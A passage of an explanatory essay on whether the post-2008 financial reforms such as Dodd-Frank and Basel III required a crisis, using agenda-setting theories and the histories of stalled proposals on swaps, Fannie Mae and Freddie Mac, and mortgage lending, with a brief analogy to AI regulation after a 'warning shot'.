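# Whether the post-2008 financial reforms required a crisis

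## What were the reforms, and what would it mean for them to need a crisis?

After the financial collapse of 2008, governments rewrote much of their banking law. In the United States, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act, which President Barack Obama signed on July 21, 2010. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and bank supervisors from 27 jurisdictions agree on common standards, published a new set called Basel III in December 2010. American and international regulators also began to apply stricter supervision to systemically important firms, those whose failure could damage the wider financial system.

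These reforms followed the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, and they may not have been possible without it. But saying that they needed a crisis combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The question matters outside finance too. Anyone who expects serious AI law only after a "warning shot", an AI incident that does limited harm but reveals a much larger danger, holds a view about how laws like these come about.

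### The collapse of 2007–2008

Average US house prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2006. Weinberg recounts in *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath* that lenders helped fuel the boom with "subprime" mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit. The lenders repackaged these loans into securities and sold them. When prices began to decline in 2007, investors could not tell where the losses would fall.

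The losses on subprime mortgages were not enormous. *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (Bernanke 2012), by the chairman of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) at the time, put the subprime mortgages outstanding in 2007 at well under $1 trillion, and noted that world stock markets can lose more in a day than subprime lenders lost in the whole crisis. The damage came from financial firms' use of money borrowed overnight or for days to fund long-term assets. When the lenders took fright, they withdrew together, much as depositors do in a bank run. The firms then had to sell assets quickly, which pushed down prices and weakened everyone who held similar ones.

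Bear Stearns, an investment bank, nearly failed in March 2008, and the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy it. The worst came in September, and the Congressional Research Service gives the sequence in *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2017). The government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs) that buy and guarantee US mortgages. Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, filed for bankruptcy. The insurer AIG could not post the collateral it owed on its derivatives, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion. Investors fled money market funds, which many used like cash, after one fund lost money on Lehman's debt. Congress then approved a $700 billion rescue programme. US output fell 4.3 percent from peak to trough, by Weinberg's account, and unemployment rose from under 5 percent to 10 percent.

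### Capital, liquidity and systemic risk

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners and can absorb losses. If a bank has $100 of assets and $97 of debt, a $4 loss wipes out the owners' $3 and leaves the bank owing more than it owns. A capital requirement sets the minimum share of a bank's assets that owners' money must fund. Regulators usually weight the assets by risk, so that a safe government bond requires less capital than a risky loan. A leverage ratio compares capital with total unweighted assets, which gives some protection if the risk weights are wrong.

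Liquidity is the ability to pay debts as they come due. A firm can own more than it owes and still fail if its lenders want cash sooner than it can raise it. Bernanke describes how this happened in the repo market, where firms take short-term loans against securities and the lender holds back a safety margin, or "haircut". If the haircut is 2 percent, a firm can borrow $98 against $100 of bonds. If the lender asks for 20 percent at the next renewal, the firm gets only $80 and has to find $18 at once, probably by selling bonds into a falling market.

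Systemic risk is the danger that trouble of this sort spreads until the financial system stops working. A single firm cannot protect itself against this risk, and supervisors who check firms one at a time can miss it. Macroprudential regulation is meant to fill that gap by keeping the whole system stable. According to Bernanke, before the crisis no public body in the United States or most other advanced economies had the mandate or enough authority to regulate in this way.

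### What each reform does

The Dodd-Frank Act touched almost every financial market, but five parts of it matter most here.

The Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which is chaired by the Treasury Secretary and includes the heads of the federal financial regulators. The council looks for risks that fall between regulators' jurisdictions. It has few rule-making or enforcement powers of its own.

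The Dodd-Frank Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Seven federal agencies had previously shared the job of protecting borrowers, and the one responsible for mortgage brokers and payday lenders had no power to examine them regularly. The bureau took over most of the rule-writing and gained the power to examine those businesses regularly.

The Act also changed the market for swaps, which are derivative contracts made privately between two parties. Their value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or another company's solvency. A 2000 law had left most swaps unregulated. Dodd-Frank requires many of them to go through a clearinghouse, which guarantees payment to both sides and collects collateral over the life of the contract. AIG had sold protection against default without posting such collateral, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the firm would have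 been unlikely to build such a large position if it had been required to post it.

Orderly liquidation deals with the choice officials faced in September 2008 between letting a giant firm go through ordinary bankruptcy, as Lehman did, and rescuing it, as they rescued AIG. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation already had a procedure for winding up failed banks. The Act creates a similar procedure for other large financial companies if regulators find that an ordinary bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. The corporation may borrow from the Treasury to fund the liquidation, and must recover any shortfall from the financial industry.

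The Volcker rule stops banks from trading risky assets for their own profit and limits their stakes in hedge funds and private equity funds. Banks may still hedge their risks, make markets for customers and trade government securities.

The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2010) regulates banks' balance sheets. It raises the amount of capital banks must hold and narrows what counts, so that most core capital must be common shares and retained earnings, which directly absorb losses. It adds a leverage ratio as a backstop, and buffers that banks build up in good years and may draw down in bad ones. It also introduces two liquidity rules, where no internationally harmonised standard had existed. One requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive thirty days of severe stress, and the other requires stable funding to match its assets over a year. According to the *Basel III* page of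 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, the standards are minimum requirements that members commit to apply at home, so they do not bind banks directly.

Designation as systemically important overlaps with both. Dodd-Frank automatically put every US bank holding company with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter rules, and Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion in 2018 (Lux, Mistry and Sapozhnikov, 2025, *An Overview of the Dodd-Frank Act and its Evolution*). These firms face annual stress tests and must write "living wills" that explain how they could be wound up. FSOC decides case by case whether to designate insurers and other non-banks. Internationally, the largest banks must hold extra capital, a requirement that BIS's *Overview of Basel III and related post-crisis reforms* (2017) lists among the macroprudential parts of the package.

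FSOC is not currently using its power to designate non-banks. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reported in March 2026 that FSOC had designated no firm in over a decade and that none of its earlier designations remained in effect. The FSOC committee that handles designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, according to *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) by CIGFO, a council of federal inspectors general.

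### Four readings of "required a crisis"

The claim that the reforms needed the collapse can mean at least four things.

| Reading | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for any reform | Without the collapse, governments would have tightened none of these rules | A single tightening that was on course to happen anyway |
| Necessary for reform of this size | Without it, smaller changes might have passed, but nothing as broad | A comparably broad package that passed in calm times |
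| Necessary for reform by 2010 | Without it, reform would have come later, if at all | Measures close to adoption before September 2008 |
| Sufficient for reform | Given the collapse, reform was bound to follow | A comparable shock that left the law alone, or faults exposed in 2008 that legislators did not fix |

If the collapse was necessary for any reform at any date, it was also necessary for large reform and for early reform. But it could have been necessary for large or early reform without being necessary for smaller or later reform. The claim that it was necessary for any reform at all is therefore the strongest of the necessity claims and the easiest to refute. Size and timing are independent, since a broad package might have arrived in 2018 or a modest one in 2009. A crisis can be necessary but not sufficient if reform also needs a willing majority and a workable bill.

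The readings give different answers for mortgage lending. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, an independent panel that investigated the causes of the crisis, concluded that the Federal Reserve could have stemmed the flow of bad mortgages by setting prudent lending standards. The Fed already had the power to do this and did not use it. If it would have used that power in 2012 without a collapse, then the collapse was necessary for mortgage reform by 2010, but not for mortgage reform eventually. The collapse may also have been necessary for reform on the scale of Dodd-Frank, which set up a separate bureau with authority over 19 existing consumer laws and a budget that does not depend on annual votes in Congress. But the Fed's having the power is poor evidence that it would have used it, and its years of inaction suggest that it would not have.

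The word "without" is also ambiguous. Whether the reforms would have happened without a crisis depends on whether one removes the whole housing bust or only the panic of September 2008. *Over the Cliff*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describes the disruption up to the middle of 2008 as significant but fairly mild. A world without the panic would still have had falling house prices, foreclosures and the rescue of Bear Stearns.

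A world without the 2008 collapse would also have had the same fragile banks. Bernanke separates the triggers of the crisis, such as subprime losses, from the vulnerabilities that amplified them, such as thin capital and dependence on overnight borrowing. Without the 2008 trigger, the vulnerabilities would have remained, and another trigger could quite possibly have caused a collapse in 2011 or 2014. Reform in that world would not show that reform can happen without a crisis. A counterfactual that removes only the September panic is easier to assess, because there is a record of what officials were already proposing in the months before it.

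### What evidence can bear on a counterfactual

That record of earlier proposals is the most direct evidence. In March 2008, six months before Lehman failed, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson published a "Blueprint for a Modernized Financial Regulatory Structure", so reorganising the regulators was on the Treasury's agenda before the panic. But a published plan is far from having the votes to pass, and this one appeared after months of turmoil in the credit markets, so it is little evidence of what would have happened without the housing bust. Warnings are weaker evidence. Econofact's *The Dodd–Frank Financial Reform* mentions Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor who by 2007 had drawn attention to unscrupulous mortgage lending. His case shows that people understood the problem, but that this had not been enough to bring about reform. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission attributes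 much of this to politics. In its account, regulators who lacked authority could have asked for it but too often lacked the will, while the industry lobbied hard to weaken existing rules.

If the 2008 collapse produced reform by exposing particular faults, the reforms should match those faults. Swaps clearing matches the fault exposed at AIG well, and orderly liquidation matches the one exposed at Lehman, but other provisions match none. Dodd-Frank lets the Federal Reserve limit the fees that merchants pay when customers use debit cards, which was a dispute between shops and banks. It also makes most large hedge-fund advisers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, although the Congressional Research Service observes that hedge-fund failures apparently did not play a prominent role in 2008. Such provisions needed a large bill that was going to pass, and a bill other than Dodd-Frank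 might have carried them.

The history of the hedge-fund provision bears on whether a crisis is enough to produce reform. In 1998 the fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a private rescue worth billions because it feared for the wider system. The episode cost the public little and did not produce tighter law. Most hedge-fund advisers stayed outside the registration rules for another twelve years, and in 2000 Congress passed the law that exempted most swaps. The far larger shock of 2008 did not produce everything reformers wanted either. Econofact points out that car dealers successfully lobbied to be exempt from the consumer bureau's authority, and that Congress did not restore the old separation between commercial and investment banks.

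Comparing countries can test whether reform requires a crisis at home. Several Basel Committee members were far from the centre of the crisis, and the Committee notes that the crisis reached such countries indirectly, through scarcer credit and weaker demand for their exports. They still agreed to Basel III. But these cases are not independent, because the standard was drafted after a collapse elsewhere, so the countries' agreement is weak evidence of what would have happened without any collapse. Rules that a country tightened on its own before 2007 would be much better evidence.

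Other periods offer independent cases, but their economies were very different. The main elements of American bank regulation date from the bank runs of the Great Depression, which fits the idea that big reform follows big crises. But a search that starts from famous crises and looks for the laws that followed will miss any law passed in quiet times. Congress passed an important one in 2000, the swaps exemption, so it can legislate on finance without a collapse. That law loosened the rules, though, and it is harder to find a legislature that tightened them in a quiet year.

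## How does a disaster change which laws can pass?

Legislators have far more proposals than they can take up, and a disaster can move one to the top of the list. The best-known account of how this works is political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which draws on his interviews with people involved in US health and transport policy. In his account, a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for a new law, and its effect depends on which proposals are ready and who holds power.

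### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon started from the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts that, in this model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably. People often already have a solution they like and look for a problem that would justify it.

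Kingdon applied this idea to the US federal government and described three "streams" that run largely independently. The problem stream contains the conditions that people in government have come to see as problems. Officials learn of them from indicators such as the unemployment rate, evaluations of existing programmes, or a sudden event.

The policy stream contains proposals that specialists inside and outside government draft, criticise and revise, often for years. A proposal does better if it is technically feasible, affordable, attractive to the public and fits decision-makers' values, according to Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*. The politics stream contains the balance of parties, the preferences of interest groups, and the national mood as elected officials perceive it.

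A proposal can pass when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon called the limited period when this happens a policy window. Someone still has to attach the proposal to the problem and push it through, and Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who invest their time and reputation in doing this. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes his line that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". They have to prepare early because attention can shift in days, while a workable bill takes much longer to write. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) think most windows for major change close before anyone can use them.

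Paulson's "Blueprint" had already been proposed when Lehman Brothers failed. It may have lacked either urgency or a majority in Congress. A panic creates urgency directly, but it can create a majority only by changing legislators' minds or helping to replace them.

In Kingdon's model, a window can also open without a disaster, when an indicator worsens or an election changes who is in charge. Americans elected a new president and a more Democratic Congress in November 2008, which could have opened a window by itself. But the panic came only two months before the vote and probably affected it, so without the panic, Congress might also have been different.

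Kingdon also held that focusing events, his term for crises and disasters that suddenly draw attention to a problem, need an "accompaniment". According to Thomas Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Kingdon meant that these events draw on existing ideas and have more effect when similar events come close together. All the mentions of aviation accidents in Kingdon's transport interviews came in 1979, after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and two aircraft collided over San Diego within a year of each other. People can dismiss one accident as a fluke more easily than two. The near-failure of Bear Stearns in March 2008 may similarly have made it harder to treat Lehman's failure that September as an isolated case.

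### Was the 2008 crisis a focusing event?

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely. He included disasters, symbols that suddenly catch on, and the personal experiences of policymakers. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland proposed a narrower definition that researchers could test. The event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must do harm, or reveal the possibility of harm, that is or could be concentrated in a definable area or "community of interest", meaning a group with a common stake. Policymakers and the public must learn of it "virtually simultaneously" (1997 wording, quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021).

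The 2008 crisis meets some of these conditions easily and others only if one looks at September alone.

| Condition | The panic of September 2008 | The whole crisis from 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes: Lehman's bankruptcy and AIG's rescue came within days of each other | No: it built up for more than a year |
| Relatively rare | Yes | Yes: the worst since the 1930s |
| Harmful, or a sign of harm to come | Yes | Yes |
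| Harm concentrated in a place or community of interest | Partly: the first losses fell on financial firms and their creditors | No: unemployment rose across the economy |
| Policymakers and public learn of it together | Mostly: officials knew of the firms' troubles slightly earlier | No: specialists had warnings well before most voters |

Concentrated harm is the hardest of the definition's conditions to apply to 2008, and the crisis seems to fit it poorly. The crisis began in American mortgages and reached countries that had hardly any of them. Bank creditors, or homeowners facing foreclosure, could count as a community of interest, but if everyone with a job or savings also counts as one, the condition no longer excludes anything.

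A crisis can fail to meet much of Birkland's definition and still dominate the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues applied the same definition to the COVID-19 pandemic and found that it was rare and harmful but not sudden, not local, and known to officials before the public. But when they compared six sets of disease outbreaks over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020, COVID-19 cases had the strongest association with mentions of these diseases in the *Congressional Record*.

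DeLeo and colleagues suggest classifying crises by how quickly evidence of harm accumulates and how long the effects last. They name recessions among the longer crises the theory needs to cover. In their account, a crisis that escalates quickly and then persists can open several windows for passing laws, and the laws passed during it mostly provide relief. They counted eleven federal COVID-19 laws by the third quarter of 2020, including a $2 trillion relief act. They judged that none of these laws changed institutions to prevent another pandemic, though their data end during the pandemic.

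Congress approved the $700 billion bank rescue programme in October 2008, within weeks of the financial panic. The Dodd-Frank reforms became law almost two years later, in 2010. The two laws may have depended on separate political opportunities. If so, the reasons Congress rescued the banks would not explain why it later regulated them.

### The circularity objection

If scholars call an event "focusing" only after policy has changed, the claim that focusing events change policy is true by definition. The same objection applies to calling an AI incident a "warning shot" only after governments have acted on it.

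Birkland's answer is to define a *potential* focusing event by conditions that describe the event itself, so an observer can check them before anyone has introduced a bill. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the event then drew attention or changed policy. The near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management was sudden and alarming but led to no tighter law. A researcher who collected only events that led to laws would leave it out and so overestimate the effect of such events.

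This deals with the circular definition, but it does not make the theory predictive. Birkland concedes that it is "entirely retrodictive", meaning that nobody can know how much an event will focus attention until they have watched what follows. His work looks for effects in the two years after an event, though he accepts that some fade sooner and others take longer. Dodd-Frank became law 22 months after Lehman's bankruptcy but 28 months after the rescue of Bear Stearns, so it falls within the two years if we count from Lehman but not if we count from Bear Stearns. This is a reason not to put much weight on the two-year limit, which Birkland uses to study attention, not as a deadline for legislation.

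### What Birkland found in four kinds of disaster

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to Deegan's *Extreme Event Agenda Setting and Decision Making*, Birkland examined congressional hearings, testimony and legislation before and after disasters over some thirty years. He also recorded each event's size, such as deaths or the value of damaged property, and its scope, meaning how many people it might reasonably affect. He could then see which of these went with more attention. Birkland later said that he measured how much Congress discussed an issue, not what people said about it, so more testimony after a disaster could come from opponents of reform as well as supporters.

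*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reports that most of the events it studied changed which issues dominated discussion in their field. But disasters of equal size had different effects. Drawing on Birkland's book, Deegan writes that some potential focusing events became actual ones because of existing conditions, including the strength of the coalitions that wanted change.

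Deegan observed that in hearings between 1980 and 1999, a science and technology subcommittee handled earthquake policy and relied on scientific experts, while a public works subcommittee handled hurricane policy and used far less scientific evidence. After an earthquake, then, Congress hears from an organised group of specialists who can say what should change before the next one. Without such a group, it is easier to agree on money for repairs. An organised community has already done the slow work of developing proposals in the policy stream, and it can keep pressing its case after news coverage fades.

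The 1989 oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* caused a great deal of visible damage, and there was an organised community concerned with oil spills. After the spill, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and named particular spills. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they discussed oil spills in general and avoided linking them to the *Exxon Valdez*. People had been arguing over oil spill legislation for years before the tanker ran aground. The spill ended this long deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

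In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly melted down, but by all accounts nobody died and there was no visible damage. The nuclear industry was much readier to testify than the oil industry would be after the *Exxon Valdez*, and it presented the accident as a success, arguing that the plant's backup systems had worked. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that the decisive change had come by 1974, five years before the accident, when the small group of officials and legislators who had promoted nuclear power had already lost control of the issue. Many people still credit Three Mile Island with ending the growth of American nuclear power, but looking only at what happened after 1979 overstates the accident's effect. The same mistake is possible with the 2008 financial crisis.

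These findings come from four fields in one country, none of them finance. Hurricanes have no industry behind them to lobby against new laws, whereas banks are well organised and have a great deal to lose from regulation. The oil and nuclear cases are closer comparisons because each involved an industry with reasons to resist. They suggest that which laws can pass depends partly on what the industry can plausibly claim after a disaster and partly on how well its critics have organised.

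### Long pressure and sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones argue that policy on most issues stays nearly the same for years and then changes a great deal in a short time, a pattern they call "punctuated equilibrium". During the stable years, a "policy monopoly", usually a few committees, agencies and firms, controls the issue and benefits from the existing arrangements. Politicians can attend to only a few issues at once, so they overlook warnings about the others, and policy errors accumulate until they can no longer be ignored. The issue then attracts mostly hostile attention, and the monopoly breaks down. Politicians make large changes, and may go too far, before policy settles again.

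Kingdon's model makes the timing of reform look largely like luck, since the separate streams of problems, policies and politics have to meet. Punctuated equilibrium theory adds that pressure for change can build while policy stays the same. If this describes finance before 2008, the years of inaction on mortgages and swaps were making a large reform more likely, and the collapse mainly determined when it came. The collapse would then have been necessary for reform by 2010, but not for reform of that size at some later date.

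The nuclear case also shows that a policy monopoly can break down without a disaster. This is evidence against any general claim that large changes in regulation require a disaster, but it does not refute the crisis-legislation hypothesis, which is about financial laws.

The theory has its own circularity problem, because one can always explain a large change by saying that pressure had built up, and a quiet decade by saying that it had not built up enough. Testing the theory therefore requires evidence of pressure from before the change. If proposals to regulate mortgage lending or the GSEs gained support from year to year before 2008, pressure was probably building. If they kept failing by the same margins, the collapse did more than speed up a change that was already coming.

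### Four ways a crisis could help

These theories suggest at least four ways the collapse could have helped reforms pass. They can operate together, but each leads to different predictions about which proposals passed and when.

The simplest mechanism is that a disaster draws attention to an issue. Specialist committees and agencies can deal with many issues at once, but Congress as a whole takes up only a few at a time. Birkland argues that an event can move an issue from the specialists to the whole Congress. If attention explains what passed after the 2008 crisis, proposals that had waited for lack of time should have passed soon afterwards with little change. Hearings and news coverage should also have increased before the votes, and measures still unfinished when coverage declined should have failed.

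Attention helps a proposal much less if legislators have already considered and rejected it. It has failed at a veto point, a stage where a committee, chamber, president or court can stop it, and publicity does not remove the veto point. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention. People blamed those of the late 1990s on everything from guns to video games, but Birkland and his colleague Regina Lawrence found that Congress mostly passed harsher penalties and more money for school security. Birkland attributes this largely to constitutional limits on what Congress can do. DeLeo and colleagues add that on such divisive issues, each side floods the debate with its own explanation to keep the other's off the agenda. If reforms had stalled before 2008 because they lost votes, attention alone would poorly explain why they passed later.

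Visible victims might also have helped the reforms pass. *Catastrophic Politics* (Atkeson and Maestas, 2012) argues that strong emotions during a catastrophe can move public opinion, particularly when people also blame the government. Television viewers could see oil-covered birds in Alaska but not much at Three Mile Island. In the financial crisis, families who lost their homes were easy to show and to sympathise with, while hardly anyone could picture the damage from an uncleared swap. If this mechanism mattered, protections for borrowers should have advanced further than rules on capital or derivatives, and legislators should have used stories of individual households to argue for those protections. Strict rules on technical matters that no identifiable group of voters had complained about would be evidence against it.

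A crisis can also discredit the opponents of reform, as when the oil industry found it difficult to defend itself in public, or weaken them financially, since a bankrupt firm has no money for lobbying. If this mattered in 2008, the firms that failed or needed rescuing should have lost arguments they had previously won, while industries that the public did not blame should have kept their influence. Car dealers' exemption from the consumer bureau's authority fits this prediction, but one exemption is weak evidence. The mechanism also implies that opposition should have recovered as banks returned to profit, so provisions that regulators still had to write into detailed rules should have fared worse than those that took effect at once.

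The last mechanism is pressure for speed. Disasters create political pressure to "do something" (Birkland 2009). Supporters of change know that they have little time, and so do opponents, who try to delay action until people have begun to think about the costs. The quickest way to act is to use existing proposals, whether or not they fit the disaster. For example, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year after they happened.

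Pressure for speed explains the bank rescue better than it explains Dodd-Frank. If speed was decisive for the reforms, they should contain old proposals with little connection to the crisis, and Congress should have passed them before investigators had established what went wrong. Congress did legislate first, since the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission published its report in January 2011, six months after President Obama signed Dodd-Frank. But 22 months passed between Lehman's bankruptcy and the signing, which gave Congress far more time for hearings and amendments than it had in the autumn of 2001.

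## Which reforms stalled before 2008, and why?

Regulators, members of Congress and academics had proposed several of the main parts of Dodd-Frank before the collapse. The fate of those proposals is the best evidence of what would have happened without the collapse. Five cases left a useful record: swaps, the GSEs, mortgage lending, a consumer agency, and the structure of the regulators. Officials also did early work on bank capital and on firms that seemed too big to fail, but mostly outside Congress.

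### Swaps

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises exchanges for futures, which are standard contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. Swaps trade "over the counter", away from any exchange. In 1993 the CFTC exempted swaps from almost all its rules except those against fraud and manipulation. The exemption covered only swaps that were between institutions or wealthy individuals, had no standardised terms and were not traded on a shared platform.

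By 1998 the market was outgrowing these conditions. According to the CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), some swaps were becoming standardised and firms were proposing to clear them centrally. Outstanding interest rate and currency contracts had a notional value of $28.7 trillion, about two and a half times the total at the end of 1994. Notional value is the amount used to calculate payments, so it greatly overstates what the parties stand to lose. The CFTC put the contracts' market value at about $860 billion.

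Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC from 1996 to 1999, issued a "concept release" on May 7, 1998. A concept release is a set of questions that agencies publish before deciding whether to propose a rule. The questions covered clearing, registration, capital, record-keeping and reporting, among other topics. The CFTC said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and might loosen its rules. Any new restriction would need another round of public comment and would apply only to future contracts.

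Three more powerful officials objected the same day: Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chair Alan Greenspan, and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Chair Arthur Levitt. In *Joint Statement by Treasury Secretary Robert E. Rubin* (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, 1998), they expressed "grave concerns" and questioned how far the CFTC's jurisdiction over swaps went.

Their main argument was that the CFTC would increase doubt about whether swaps were legally enforceable simply by asking how to regulate them. The law generally required futures to trade on an exchange, so if a court decided that a swap was a future, the contract might be unenforceable and the losing party could refuse to pay. Regulators and industry officials also warned that the business could move overseas, according to American Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone*. The legal worry was reasonable,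 since doubt about trillions of dollars of contracts could have frightened traders. But Born had left the existing exemptions in force, and Congress could have made swaps enforceable and regulated them at the same time.

The Treasury drafted a bill to restrict the CFTC. In July 1998, the agency's chairperson, Brooksley Born, told the Senate Agriculture Committee that the bill would prevent the CFTC from acting even in an emergency (*Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, 1998).

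Within two months, an emergency came at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM). The fund had bet, broadly, that the gaps between the prices of safer and riskier securities would narrow. It started 1998 with $4.8 billion of capital, and at the end of August it held more than $125 billion of assets. At that ratio, a 4 percent fall in their value would wipe out the owners. The fund also had swaps with a notional value of more than $750 billion. When Russia stopped paying some of its debts in August, investors everywhere moved into safer securities and the gaps widened. LTCM lost $1.8 billion that month, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999). On September 23, fourteen of the firms that dealt with LTCM agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90 percent of the fund.

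LTCM had told its creditors very little, and each could see only its own dealings with the fund, so none of them restrained its total borrowing. Born had raised the question of reporting in her concept release four months earlier. On October 1, she told Congress that LTCM had shown an "immediate and pressing need" to examine gaps in regulation (CFTC, 1998).

The chairmen of the Senate and House agriculture committees, which oversee the CFTC, had written to Rubin the day before to ask that the President's Working Group study swaps. The group consists of the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Fed, the SEC and the CFTC. Senator Richard Lugar later told a Senate hearing that the request had followed not only LTCM's near-collapse but also signs that the CFTC might regulate swaps on its own. That October, Congress used a spending bill to impose a six-month moratorium on new CFTC rules for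 swaps, according to *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government.

The Working Group's April 1999 report on LTCM, which Born signed, warned that "even painful lessons recede from memory with time". It recommended only that hedge funds disclose more, that banks manage their risks better, and that regulators be able to learn more about brokers' unregulated affiliates. It mentioned possible stronger measures but recommended none of them. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *Long-Term Capital Management* that regulators were still watching firms and markets one at a time and missing the links between industries. In 2000 the Treasury supported a bill that would have required only the largest hedge funds to publish information about their risks, but Congress did not pass it.

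Born had left office by November 1999, when the President's Working Group on Financial Markets published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act*. The group's members, who now included her successor, William Rainer, unanimously advised Congress to exclude most swaps between sophisticated parties from the Commodity Exchange Act. They wanted a regulator to oversee any clearinghouse for swaps but did not propose requiring anyone to use one.

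Congress mostly followed this advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000. In *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, Jickling (2003) calls it the most significant change to derivatives regulation in 25 years. Congress passed it in an omnibus bill, as the last act of the session.

LTCM was the kind of event that Kingdon thought could open a policy window, but the proposal that was ready and had powerful backers was the exemption. Nothing in this record suggests that stricter rules on swaps were coming. Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss* reports that Rubin has since said he supported closer scrutiny of derivatives but did not think it politically feasible at the time. The 2000 Act also made later reform harder, because tightening the rules would now take an Act of Congress, whereas in 1998 a vote of the CFTC's commissioners might have been enough.

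### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The GSEs guarantee mortgages and also borrow money to buy mortgages and mortgage securities for themselves. In 2005 the two firms together managed about $4 trillion in mortgages, according to the trade publication Mortgage Daily. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, was weaker than the agencies that supervised banks. House and Senate bills that year would both have replaced it with a stronger, independent agency that also oversaw the Federal Home Loan Banks, as the Congressional Research Service (2005) explained.

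An attempt in 2004 had already failed. Michael Oxley, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, cancelled a committee vote on a similar bill at President George W. Bush's request, according to the committee Democrats' *Timeline for Fannie/Freddie Regulation*, which is partisan but gives dates and votes. Oxley tried again in 2005 with H.R. 1461. His committee approved it by 65 to 5, and the full House passed it by 331 to 90 on October 26, with 122 Democrats in favour. The White House announced its opposition the same day.

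Reformers disagreed about how much the GSEs should be allowed to own. The Senate bill, S. 190, told the new regulator to limit their holdings to what they needed for their public purpose. The House bill, H.R. 1461, had no such instruction, and the House resisted conservative efforts to add one, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *House Rejects Portfolio Limits on Fannie, Freddie Holdings*. The House bill also created a fund for low-income housing, which the Senate bill did not. Some House members who wanted a new regulator therefore voted against H.R. 1461. The five Republicans who opposed it in committee argued that it was too weak. Barney Frank, the committee's senior Democrat, voted against it on the floor because Republican leaders had stopped faith-based charities from using the housing fund.

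S. 190 was the White House's preferred bill. Mortgage bankers supported it, while Democrats, home builders and the GSEs opposed it. The Senate Banking Committee approved it in July 2005 on a party-line vote (11 to 9 according to Mortgage Daily, 11 to 10 according to the House Democrats' timeline), but it never reached the Senate floor. A bill with no minority support is hard to pass in the Senate because ending debate usually takes 60 votes. A spokesman for the Banking Committee told Mortgage Daily that its chairman was still looking for the consensus needed to pass the bill.

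After the 2006 elections Democrats controlled both chambers, and Frank became committee chairman. In May 2007 the House passed a new bill, H.R. 1427, by 313 to 104. House Democrats describe it as tougher than the 2005 version, and this time the White House supported it. The Senate still did not act. In January 2008 Frank offered to put GSE reform into an economic stimulus bill, but Treasury Secretary Paulson declined, citing opposition from the White House.

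By then the housing market was falling. The Senate Banking Committee approved a GSE bill on May 20, 2008, two months after the rescue of Bear Stearns. The full Senate passed a version on July 11, when investors were already losing confidence in the two firms, and Bush signed the final bill on July 30. The Housing and Economic Recovery Act created the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the regulator that reformers had wanted since at least 2004. It also gave the Treasury temporary power to put money into the GSEs. The government took control of both firms less than six weeks later, so the new agency had almost no time to supervise them before that.

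### Mortgage lending

In 2005, companies without any federal supervision made 52 percent of subprime mortgages, according to *Unsafe at Any Rate*, a 2007 essay by the law professor Elizabeth Warren in the journal *Democracy*. The rest came from banks, savings institutions and their affiliates, which were answerable to several agencies. Warren thought this made regulators timid, because a lender that disliked its regulator could reorganise and move to another.

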